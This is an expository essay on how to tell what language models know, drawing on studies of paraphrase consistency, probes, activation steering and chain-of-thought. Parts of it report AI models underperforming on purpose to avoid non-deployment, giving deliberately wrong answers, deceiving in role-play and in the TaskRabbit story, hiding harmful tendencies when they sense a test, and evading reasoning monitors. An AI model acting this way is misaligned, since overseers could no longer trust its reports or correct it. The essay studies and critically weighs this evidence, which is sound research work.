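If a model answers "Paris" when an observer asks for the capital of France, it probably wasn't guessing blindly, because it could have named thousands of other places. But a system that answered "Paris" to every question about capitals would also have been right. The observer can rule this out by asking about Italy. The model might also have stored this particular question with its answer, and she can test this by rewording the question.

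Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, did this with 13 models and four standard sets of questions. They had a language model reword each question, then discarded any version that shared at least 80 per cent of its words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks that it meant the same thing. They also set the models to choose tokens without randomness, so that different answers had to come from different wordings. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study. A question counts as having mixed results if the model's answers to its different wordings did not all receive the same mark.

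| Questions | Correct in the original wording | Correct on average over all wordings | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

Rewording the questions changes some individual results but hardly changes the average scores, because gains and losses largely cancel. A small Qwen 3 model got 16.9 per cent of the questions about misconceptions right in the original wording, and the same percentage when each question was scored by its most common result across all wordings. Yet the two results differed for 23 per cent of the questions.

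Some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning of the question. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that both versions asked the same thing in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. If each rewording had a 4 per cent chance of being faulty and every question had five rewordings, about 18 per cent of questions would have at least one faulty version. Faulty versions could explain part of the inconsistency, although Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions with stricter checks. Mixed results also include cases where a model answered wrongly in one wording and declined to answer in another, which is weak evidence about whether it had the right answer. Larger models were more consistent, and so were models that reasoned before answering. The newest models in the study date from the spring of 2025, and their successors may well do better.

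If a model gives the same correct answer however a question is worded, an observer can rule out that it is responding only to a familiar string of words. A consistent answer may still be false, because a model can repeat a popular misconception in every wording. The observer also can't yet tell whether the model connects the answer with anything else.

### Moore's paradox

Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France can infer other things from it, such as that a country governed from Lyon is not present-day France. A system that had only memorised question-answer pairs could not make such inferences. Inference is therefore better evidence of knowledge than repetition, unless the model has also memorised the conclusion. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate inference from memory using a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed in 1942.

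The puzzle concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, since it often rains without people believing it, but nobody can sensibly assert it. By asserting that it is raining, the speaker presents herself as believing it, and she then denies that she does. The absurdity disappears if a pupil reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and adds that she doesn't believe it, because reading a sentence aloud does not commit her to it.

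Zheng and colleagues tested eleven models whose weights are public, along with Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without reasoning. They built sentences from 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", attributed them to a speaker named Robin, and asked the models whether what Robin had said made sense. Overall, the models accepted ordinary sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often, and outright contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them.

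The models might have learned that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are bad. To test this, the researchers reworded the sentences, and separately kept the words the same but had Robin read the statement aloud from a worksheet. Rewording generally did not make the models more willing to accept a sentence, but having Robin read it aloud raised acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. The classroom setting alone cannot explain this increase, since it raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. When Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which was not on her worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without.

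These results show that the models do more than recognise a string of words, but not whether they work out the answer from what Robin believes or apply a rule they have read about. In their written reasoning, the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name more than 89 per cent of the time.

Zheng and colleagues asked each model how likely Robin would be to say various things in each of twelve situations. They also asked how likely she was to be in each situation, given what she had said. If a model interprets her words by working out when she would say them, its answers to the two kinds of question should be consistent. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still believes it is dangerous. Most of the models predicted that she would say it was not safe, and would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is." Yet when told that she had said this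 second sentence, they treated the situation as a possible explanation.

Mismatches of this kind occurred in 2 to 34 per cent of the relevant situations without reasoning, depending on the model family, and in 27 to 58 per cent with reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about the paradox instead of reasoning about the speaker. Their conclusion is plausible, but the mismatches are weaker evidence for it than they appear. A listener who hears a remark she thought nobody would make still has to explain it, and it is quite a good explanation that the woman who made it is frightened even though the walkway is safe.

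The study also concerns what models infer about Robin. A model could judge her sentences perfectly even if its own statements expressed no beliefs. To apply the same idea to the model itself, an observer would have to check whether it treats its answers as commitments, for example by withdrawing a claim when it admits having no grounds for it.

### Do chatbots act on what they say?

Suppose a software agent built on a language model can use a booking website, and an observer asks it for a ticket to the French capital. If it books a train to Paris, its answer about the capital shows up in its actions as well as in quizzes. Broersen argues that even this would be misleading. He accepts that chatbots have knowledge in the practical sense that a book contains it, because their answers are often right, but he claims that this knowledge never guides what they do in conversation.

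Broersen's main example is chess. A chatbot can recite all the rules, including some that many amateurs do not know, and may then play well for some time before making an illegal move. He attributes this to the chatbot having learned to describe the rules from texts about chess and to play from records of games, with nothing to make the two agree. He gives other cases in which a chatbot's conduct contradicts its words. One agreed that it should comply with users' special requests, but couldn't stop replying when he asked it to. Chatbots also apologise for a mistake and then repeat it.

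Each example has another possible explanation. A person who plays chess without seeing the board may make an illegal move because she has forgotten where a bishop is, even though she knows how bishops move. One could test whether a model has the same difficulty by showing it the whole position before every move and seeing whether the illegal moves stop. Broersen concedes that the chatbot that kept talking may have done so because the software around it always requires a reply.

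Broersen also makes a more general argument, using a hypothetical model trained on texts that state the rules of chess wrongly but record games played by the real rules. The model would learn to recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones, and nothing in its training would reveal the conflict. He concludes that when a real chatbot's words and actions agree, this is only because the people who wrote its training text usually acted in line with what they wrote. More training would improve the agreement without connecting the model's words to its actions.

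He did not train such a model, but it would probably behave roughly as he describes. The example shows that learning to predict text does not guarantee that a model's statements will guide its actions. Contradictory texts would prevent this connection between statements and actions, but it might still form in a model trained on ordinary texts, where using the stated rules helps to predict the moves.

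By Broersen's own definition, a knowledge-based system would most likely have behaved differently if its knowledge had been different. This suggests a better test, such as telling a model that knights move three squares forward in today's game and watching how it moves them. Broersen admits in a footnote that instructions in a conversation can guide a chatbot's behaviour, though he thinks they do so only because it has learned to obey. Information from training can also have wider effects. Smith and colleagues mention models that researchers trained to believe the user was of a particular gender without directly revealing that belief, which still affected how the models behaved.

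Many people also fail to act on what they know. Broersen replies that when somebody points out the contradiction, people give reasons, change their behaviour or revise their opinion, whereas a chatbot apologises because its developers trained it to. An observer can partly test for this difference by correcting the model and then giving it new problems on which the old mistake would show. If it avoids the mistake on all of them, the correction has affected its later answers as well as prompting an apology.

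### Right actions with wrong explanations

An agent may act successfully without knowing why its action works. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model make a series of adjustments to a computer system and explain each one. He then checked separately whether the adjustment helped and whether the measurements changed as the explanation predicted.

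In one task, the model tuned a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. The model had only rough indicators of what the processor was doing. In the other task, it tuned the training of a neural network and had direct access to the network's errors and training progress.

| Task | Adjustments that helped | Explanations that fitted the measurements |
|---|---|---|
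| Tuning a compiler | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning a neural network | 60% | 90% |

When tuning a compiler, the model predicted in one case that its changes would help the processor find data in its fast local memory more often. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate at which the processor failed to find data there stayed at about 22.2 per cent, so something else had caused the speedup. In the neural network task, the model recognised that a change of training method had made the process unstable. It chose a standard remedy, but the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

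Chacón Sartori suggests that the model falls back on general lore about compilers when it cannot see what is happening, and that much of this lore works even when the model misapplies the reasons for it. He cautions that the two tasks differ in many ways besides what the model could see, and that a measurement can move as predicted by coincidence. He estimates the uncertainty in the individual percentages for explanations at 10 to 15 points. The 72 per cent is also less impressive the more often a random adjustment would have helped.

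An ascription of knowledge should be limited to what the model's success depends on. A successful adjustment is some evidence that the model has information about which settings work, because it needed that information to succeed. It is no evidence that the model knows the mechanism it describes, since the adjustment would have worked just as well with a different explanation. Similarly, an agent's booking supports the claim that it knows where the French government sits, but not that it knows why.

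An observer with access to an agent's activations can compare its actions with its apparent beliefs more directly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used agents' internal representations to estimate what they took their situation to be. It also estimated their preferences, and measured how far each action fell short of the best one given those beliefs and preferences. The gap shrank after the agents reasoned, although the estimated beliefs became less definite. This is some evidence that what a model represents about its situation bears on what it does, but the size of the gap depends on how well the researchers read the activations.

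### Why a wrong answer shows less than a right one

When a model correctly gives the birthday of an obscure mathematician, the date could have come from training, from the question, or from a lucky guess. An observer can check the question and work out the odds of a guess. A wrong date has more possible explanations. The model may never have had the information, or it may have had it but failed to retrieve it, misread the question, played a character who would not know, or withheld the answer.

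Faghih and colleagues found many wrong answers of the retrievable kind. In some cases, a model failed a question in its original wording but answered it correctly in at least one other, and counting those answers raised the model's score by as much as 30 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the model has knowledge it cannot reliably retrieve.

A correct answer to one of several rewordings of a question is better evidence of knowledge when there are many possible answers. Someone who tossed a coin to answer a yes-or-no question in five different wordings would be right at least once 97 per cent of the time, but if the question asked for a birthday, luck would contribute almost nothing. In the same study, models reworded short factual questions for themselves before answering, and six out of seven then gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per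 cent of all questions, but it also attempted many more questions, and its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent. The proportion of its attempted answers that were right fell from about 19 to 15 per cent, so some of the apparent recovery may have been guesswork.

A model may also give a wrong answer because of how it interprets the user's request. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which the user asks a multiple-choice question, says that a correct answer would help him do serious harm, and demands a single letter. The language model Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter, then added a note explaining that it had tried to thwart his plan. The wrong letter does not show that the model didn't know the right answer. It is not clearly a lie either, since a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to add the note.

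*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviews several experiments in which models do worse than they can. In one, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of a set of mathematics questions correctly. The model did worse than it had without this information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In another, researchers instructed a model to answer certain questions wrongly, and it did.

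Summerfield and colleagues object that a model that fails on request is only following instructions, so the result is poor evidence that models will hide their abilities without being told to. This is a fair objection to a claim about motives, but a wrong answer still doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because the same model gave the right answers when nobody asked it to fail.

Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which models did better than chance at telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. They warn against calling this awareness. An image classifier can tell photographs of rooms from photographs of fields, but that doesn't show that it knows whether the computer it runs on is indoors. To find out whether the ability affects a model's answers, researchers would have to ask the same questions with and without signs of a test and compare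 the scores.

Training a model not to discuss something may also leave the information in place. Summerfield and colleagues note that safety training may be superficial or easy to reverse. Suppose developers train a model until it fails every question on some topic, and then brief further training on unrelated text brings the correct answers back. The new text did not contain the answers, so the model must have kept the information. If the text did cover the topic, researchers would need to give the same training to a model that had never learned the answers and see whether it caught up as quickly.

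An observer can sometimes establish that a model does not know something, and the best evidence is usually the information the model has received rather than its output. As an earlier section showed, a deterministic machine cannot know anything that its whole input history does not settle. A model whose training text ends in June, and which has received nothing since, cannot know who won a football match in August. If it names the right team, it has guessed or made a good prediction. When the relevant information did reach the model, the observer has to rely on repeated failure to answer correctly, which is stronger evidence if she varies the wording, makes sure the model is not playing a part, and removes any reason to withhold the answer.

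### Saying one thing and then another

If a model says that Paris is the capital of France in one conversation and that Lyon is in another, it has not necessarily lied, because the contradiction does not show which statement it believes, or whether it believes either. Researchers who want to build a deception detector need examples reliably labelled as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that such labels are very hard to get for this reason.

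One example comes from MASK, a set of prompts for measuring honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been an incident that only the agent knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was. Under the test's rules, this answer was dishonest because it contradicted the facts in the prompt. But Gemini also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story, so the false answer may have been part of the fiction rather than an attempt to deceive.

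Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to encounter prompts like this in real use. Most found them much less plausible than prompts from actual users. The question might have made the models suspicious, so the researchers also asked Gemini, more neutrally, to guess the prompt writer's job. Gemini very often guessed that the writer was an AI safety researcher. But this does not prove that Gemini had treated the scene as fiction before anyone asked.

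In another prompt, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a language model from another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, and stopped only when given strong evidence or something close to a trick. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They suggest that the original prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its statement that it was Qwen was an honest mistake, even though it contradicted what Gemini says elsewhere.

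The researchers inferred that Gemini believed it was Qwen partly from how firmly it stuck to the claim, but a determined liar would stick to it too. They recognise that asking the same question in several ways is normally a good method for finding out what a model believes, but may fail when the model is keeping up a lie. Investigators then have to rely on what the model says in other conversations, where its beliefs may be different.

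We often settle such questions about people by looking at what they do. If a man tells his guests that the ice is safe but walks round the lake himself, we trust his actions over his words. A chatbot that only exchanges messages doesn't allow this comparison, because all its actions are statements. This makes it especially hard to infer both its beliefs and its goals from the same behaviour, a problem described in an earlier section. Smith and colleagues think that agents that edit files or use other software may give clearer evidence, since they can act against what they say. But real tasks also add more possible explanations for what an agent does.

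### What researchers learned from a horse and some apes

Psychologists have long studied creatures that cannot reliably tell them what they know. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by stamping his hoof. He was usually right, but he was responding to cues that his trainer gave unknowingly. His correct answers relied on information about the trainer rather than about numbers.

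Summerfield and colleagues compare research on deceptive AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers took this as a new phrase, but she may have been signing separately for two things in front of her, and one case is not enough to tell which. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised another chimpanzee, Nim, and at first hoped for similar results. When he analysed recordings of all Nim's exchanges with his trainers, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" had sixteen signs and consisted of repeated demands for an orange.

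Terrace succeeded because he counted everything and considered a more mundane explanation, that Nim made signs more or less at random until he got what he wanted. Summerfield and colleagues find that much of the research on scheming AI does neither. For example, people often repeat the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a puzzle meant to keep out machines, but fewer mention that a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also recommend changing a test's scenario while keeping the conflict in it. If a model wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down, researchers could test whether it also wavers when told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another is better. If it does, its wavering over the shutdown order does not show that it wants to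 stay switched on.

When a language model picks up cues to the expected answer, as Clever Hans did from his questioners, the cues are usually in the prompt. Researchers have added hints to multiple-choice questions and found that models often switch to the suggested answer, frequently without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. A question that hints at the right answer therefore tests whether a model can use hints. To test its knowledge, an observer can remove the hint, or replace it with one that points to a wrong answer and see whether the model follows it.

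One advantage of studying animals is that we know roughly what they want. Smith and colleagues point out that an observer can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and work out from its actions what it believes about the food or the predator. They also describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, the simpler explanation seems more likely. To run the same experiment on a language model, we would need some idea of what the model wanted, and researchers disagree about whether such models want anything.

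Experiments on language models are much easier to repeat than experiments on animals. A dog that has faced a sceptical owner once may behave differently the next time, and nobody can return it to its earlier state. A researcher who has a model's weights can start it from the same state many times, change one word of the prompt, and see what difference that makes.

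## What partial access to a network's internals adds

A researcher who can restart a language model from the same state can usually also copy its activations and search them for information that never appears in its answers. The resulting picture is nearly always partial, because a probe reduces thousands of activations to a single number and nobody knows what most of the other activations represent. Even a partial reading can settle some questions that behaviour leaves open.

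### How a reading changes the bounds

Here, a reading is any measurement whose result depends only on the machine's local state. A probe with fixed weights qualifies because it computes its output from the activations alone, but a gauge that sometimes sticks does not, because its result also depends on whether it is stuck.

As described in an earlier section, if a deterministic machine always starts in the same state, its cell (the set of points at which it is in its present state) lies inside the set of points with an equivalent input history. Reading part of the machine's internals narrows that outer set.

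1. At every point in the cell, the machine is in its present state, so its input history is equivalent to the actual one.
2. The state determines the reading, so the reading is also the same at every point in the cell.
3. The cell therefore lies inside the set of points that have both an equivalent input history and the same reading. If p is true throughout this smaller set, it is true throughout the cell, and the machine knows p.

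A reading can thus raise the lower bound on what the machine knows, and it can never reduce it.

Internal access can also lower the upper bound. Suppose the observer shows that a different input history would have left the machine in exactly its present state. Every point with that history then belongs to the cell. If p is false at any of them, the machine does not know p, even if its actual inputs settle the matter. The cell now lies between two sets that are closer together:

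> points with the actual input history, or one shown to lead to the same state ⊆ points with the same local state ⊆ points with an equivalent input history and the same reading

The parity box lights its lamp after an odd number of 1s. After the inputs 1, 0, 1, an observer cannot tell from its behaviour whether it has stored the bits. Suppose a probe on the place where the storing box keeps its third bit reads 1. The third bit was 1 in every history with this reading, so the box knows that it was 1. The reading and the box's behaviour can also establish something together that neither establishes alone. The unlit lamp shows that the number of 1s is even. If the box never receives more than three bits and the third was 1, exactly one of the first two must also have been 1, so the box knows this too.

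If she opens the two-state box instead, she can confirm that 1, 1, 0 would have left it in the same state, which rules out knowledge of the third bit. A better probe would not help, because it would give the same reading after either sequence.

It is easier to show that two states differ than that they are the same, because one differing reading is enough. To prove sameness, the observer has to compare every part of the state, or understand the machine well enough to know that nothing else could differ. For example, if developers delete a web page before training, the model's weights will be the same whatever the page said. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that two states are the same. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that probes of networks trained on Othello gave very different results depending on whether researchers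 described the board as black and white or as "my turn" and "your turn". A researcher who had tried only the less successful description might have concluded that the information was missing.

Real probes also make mistakes. If the probe sometimes reads 1 when the third bit was 0, its reading no longer guarantees that the box knows the bit.

### Information that a network never uses

According to the derivation, the storing box knows its third bit, although nothing the box does depends on that bit. An elaborate probe makes the problem worse. If the box stored a long number, a probe could compute whether the number was prime, and by the derivation the box would know the answer, even though it only held the information and the probe did the arithmetic. Researchers often use linear probes for this reason. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results,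 so the network must already have done most of the computation.

Even a simple probe can find information that the network ignores. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) discusses the objection that correlations are easy to find, as in the earlier example of the rock. He divides the common theories of what an internal state represents into two groups, those based on information, meaning what normally causes the state, and those based on use, meaning what the state goes on to cause. Many philosophers now combine the two, because information works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use often leaves several interpretations open. A probe provides evidence only about the information a state carries.

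*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they doubt that its behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. We can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering her a dollar if the claim she picks is true. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

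Some of their examples involve a direction in the network's activations. We can treat the activations at one layer as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe measures how far the point lies along one direction in that space. If true statements lie towards one end and false statements towards the other, the direction may represent truth. Each of the four conditions excludes some probes.

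- *Accuracy.* The readings should mostly be correct on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well at telling true statements from false ones. Their data contained statements like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they had trained the probes on other negations.
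- *Coherence.* The readings should be logically consistent and should not change when somebody rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Collin Burns and colleagues designed a method that searches for consistent readings, but it too proved unreliable when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences with negations.
- *Uniformity.* The same method of reading should work across different subjects. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. A probe that relied on one of these directions could misread statements of the other kind.
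- *Use.* The model should rely on the representation when it produces its output, in the way that a believer relies on a belief. The probe for the storing box's third bit is perfectly accurate but fails this condition.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four as matters of degree and describe uniformity as partly a practical requirement. A model might track the truth differently for each subject, but an observer could not then use a probe trained on geography to find out what it believes about medicine.

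A probe can be accurate and coherent and still detect something other than truth. To train and test a probe, researchers need statements whose truth is not in dispute. The true ones are largely also those that most Westerners believe, or that anyone can easily verify online. A probe that detected common opinion could therefore score well and give consistent answers. It would get popular misconceptions wrong, so an observer should include plenty of those. But she cannot include open questions in economics or philosophy, because nobody could say which of the probe's answers were right.

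### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by altering its activations, as well as by removing information from them, as in the earlier example of singular and plural subjects. They run the network on some text up to a chosen layer, move the activations along the candidate direction, for instance from the "true" end towards the "false" end, and then run the remaining layers. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and compared the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" with and without such a change. If the model systematically does worse with the change, it was probably using the representation.

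Researchers have done the same with a network trained on Othello, as Chalmers describes. They found the pattern of activations for a black disc on a particular square and replaced it with the pattern for a white disc. The network then chose moves that better suited a board with a white disc there. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone, because it connects the information to the network's behaviour.

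A belief should also affect more than one kind of answer. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, the representation has affected its advice. But access to the internals does not remove the need to ascribe beliefs and goals together, because an honest model and a deceitful one both benefit from true beliefs but say different things.

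Altering activations may also simply damage the network. An observer can check for this by making an equally large change in an unrelated direction, and by asking questions that the supposed belief should not affect. She should also check how far the effect extends. Chalmers discusses models that researchers edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such a model would advise a visitor to fly to Rome to see the tower, but would not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would normally do both.

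Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe three tests of a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that seems to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers checked that descriptions of the bridge in several languages, and pictures of it, produced strong activity along the direction. They also checked that only this bridge produced the strongest activity, since otherwise the direction might have represented bridges or famous landmarks in general. Finally, they amplified the activity, and when they asked the model for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it replied "The Golden Gate Bridge itself."

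The reply shows that the direction can affect what the model says, but not that the model normally believes anything odd about the bridge. The amplification may have put the network in a state that no ordinary input would produce. An observer would not usually include such a state in any possible history, so it doesn't bear on possible-history knowledge. To find out what the network normally uses, researchers can remove or swap representations that it formed on its own.

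### Words a model is ready to say

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this in a study of concepts that a model could put into words but has not. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the final layer, where the network chooses its words. For each layer, the lens uses an average of these effects:

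> J = average of ∂(final activations at this token or a later one) / ∂(activations at this layer)

The average covers many positions in a thousand texts because, in a single text, activations may promote a word only through some peculiarity of that text. To read a new set of activations, the software multiplies them by J and applies the network's last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that activations like these tend to make the model output, immediately or later.

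In one example, researchers told the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. As it counted, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the reply.

An ordinary probe depends on labels that the researcher chooses, such as true and false. The J-lens doesn't need such labels because it interprets a model's internal states by the words they dispose the model to produce. But identifying those words isn't enough to identify a belief. Chalmers points out that a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete sentence could express a belief, a goal or something the model is only supposing.

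During safety tests, the lens sometimes listed "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed such representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it had previously concealed. This suggests that these representations affected its behaviour, whether the model had judged that the scene was invented or was only considering the possibility.

Their training experiment tests use more thoroughly. They reasoned that if a model thinks using words it might say later, then changing what it would say should change what it does, even when it never says those words. The experiment had four stages.

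1. They trained a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it in certain situations and asked it to reflect. They did not train it to behave differently in those situations.
2. They put the model in the same situations without interrupting it. Its behaviour was measurably better than before.
3. They applied the lens during these uninterrupted runs, and found words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity".
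4. They removed the representations of these words from the activations. Most of the improvement disappeared.

The last stage is the important one because removing the words would have made little difference if the training had improved the model's behaviour by some other route and left them as a by-product. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model uses these representations, but it does not show that the model acquired a belief. Thinking of honesty at the right moment might improve someone's conduct without changing their opinions.

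With all such representations suppressed, a model in the study could still write fluently and make many routine inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. A model may therefore use some information to form sentences without being able to report it or reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work, compares this distinction with the one between a person's deliberate plans and the brain circuits that control breathing. A concept may also be present when its word is not on the lens's list. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the network.

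### Comparing internal and outward scores

The experiments above alter a model or look for particular concepts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead try to measure how much factual knowledge a model's answers fail to express. They define knowledge of a fact by how well some method of scoring ranks possible answers. For one question, they take every pair consisting of a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one, and calculate:

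> K = number of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score ÷ number of pairs

A full measure would average K over all wordings of the question. A K of 1 counts as perfect knowledge of the fact under that scoring method. The same definition applies to internal and outward scores, so the two can be compared.

They used three outward scores. The first was the probability that the model would generate the answer, and the second adjusted this probability for the answer's length. For the third, they asked the model whether a proposed answer to a question was correct and took the probability of the token "True". The internal score came from a linear probe that used the activations for the question and answer together.

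The study tested three small models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers.

The probe ranked answers better than all three outward scores for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher than that of the best outward score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

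The practical gain was smaller. The models answered 21.2 per cent of the questions correctly when they chose the most probable token at each step, and 23.7 per cent when the researchers used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. The second figure would have been 32.0 per cent if the sampled answers had always included the correct one.

Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge. Their formal definition requires the internal score to beat every possible outward score, but they could test only three. They also used one wording per question, to save computation. Models sometimes answer correctly only when an observer rewords the question, as an earlier section described. Other outward scores or wordings may therefore reveal some of the knowledge they classed as hidden.

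The comparison also favours the probe because the researchers trained it on labelled answers to other questions, from a set of about 2,000, while the outward scores had no such training. They kept the test facts out of the probe's training, so it could not have memorised them, but it could have learned general patterns in correct answers. An outward score with similar training might have narrowed the gap.

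### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The text becomes part of the model's local state, so it can serve as a reading. If a model would write certain steps only when the tank was full, it knows that the tank is full when it writes them, even if the steps are about something else. But the steps are no evidence of what the model has worked out if it could write the same harmless ones whatever that was.

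Unlike activations, written reasoning is already in sentences, which is a great advantage. Chalmers discusses it as a possible route to what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. A log for a chess program might include the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. His main doubt is that written reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes what led to the answer. It may also leave out important steps. The models in the previous section that followed a hint without mentioning it did both.

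Developers still rely on a model's written reasoning to watch for misconduct, but their own tests suggest that it has become less reliable. The documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack. Monitorability is how well an observer, usually another AI system, can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but had not seen it conceal reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. The company took this to mean that the risk might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

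Most of this evidence came from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Such tests show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do unprompted, and OpenAI's other tests suggested that it was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules. A model can therefore be better behaved but harder to monitor. The ability matters to an observer even without the tendency, because the absence of a plan from a model's reasoning is good evidence that it has none only if the model cannot do the task without writing its plan down.

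Astra also uses a looped transformer, a design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more computation between written tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

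### Which evidence should come first

If written reasoning becomes less informative, observers will have to rely more on activations or on other behaviour. Philosophers disagree about which should guide the other, and the disagreement is older than language models. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson asked how we could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from his behaviour alone. David Lewis responded with a version in which the interpreter could use every physical fact about the stranger. Chalmers proposes a third version for AI systems, in which the interpreter starts from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its surroundings.

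Chalmers calls the project propositional interpretability because it aims to find a system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside, and not just its active concepts. Like Schwitzgebel with belief\*, he avoids disputes about machine minds by allowing generalised attitudes that do not require a mind. He expects the work to take decades. Researchers currently have to train a separate probe for almost every proposition, and to do so they need to know which propositions are true. Probes also reveal little about goals.

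Beckmann and Queloz are more optimistic about looking inside a network. Like Millière and Buckner, they hold that a network's training task does not determine how it works, and they look to internal evidence instead. They describe three levels of understanding. At the first, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. At the second, it links such concepts into facts and tracks how a situation changes. At the third, it replaces a store of memorised cases with a general principle, as the network that learned clock arithmetic did. They add that a model can use several mechanisms in parallel for one task, which makes its understanding very unlike ours.

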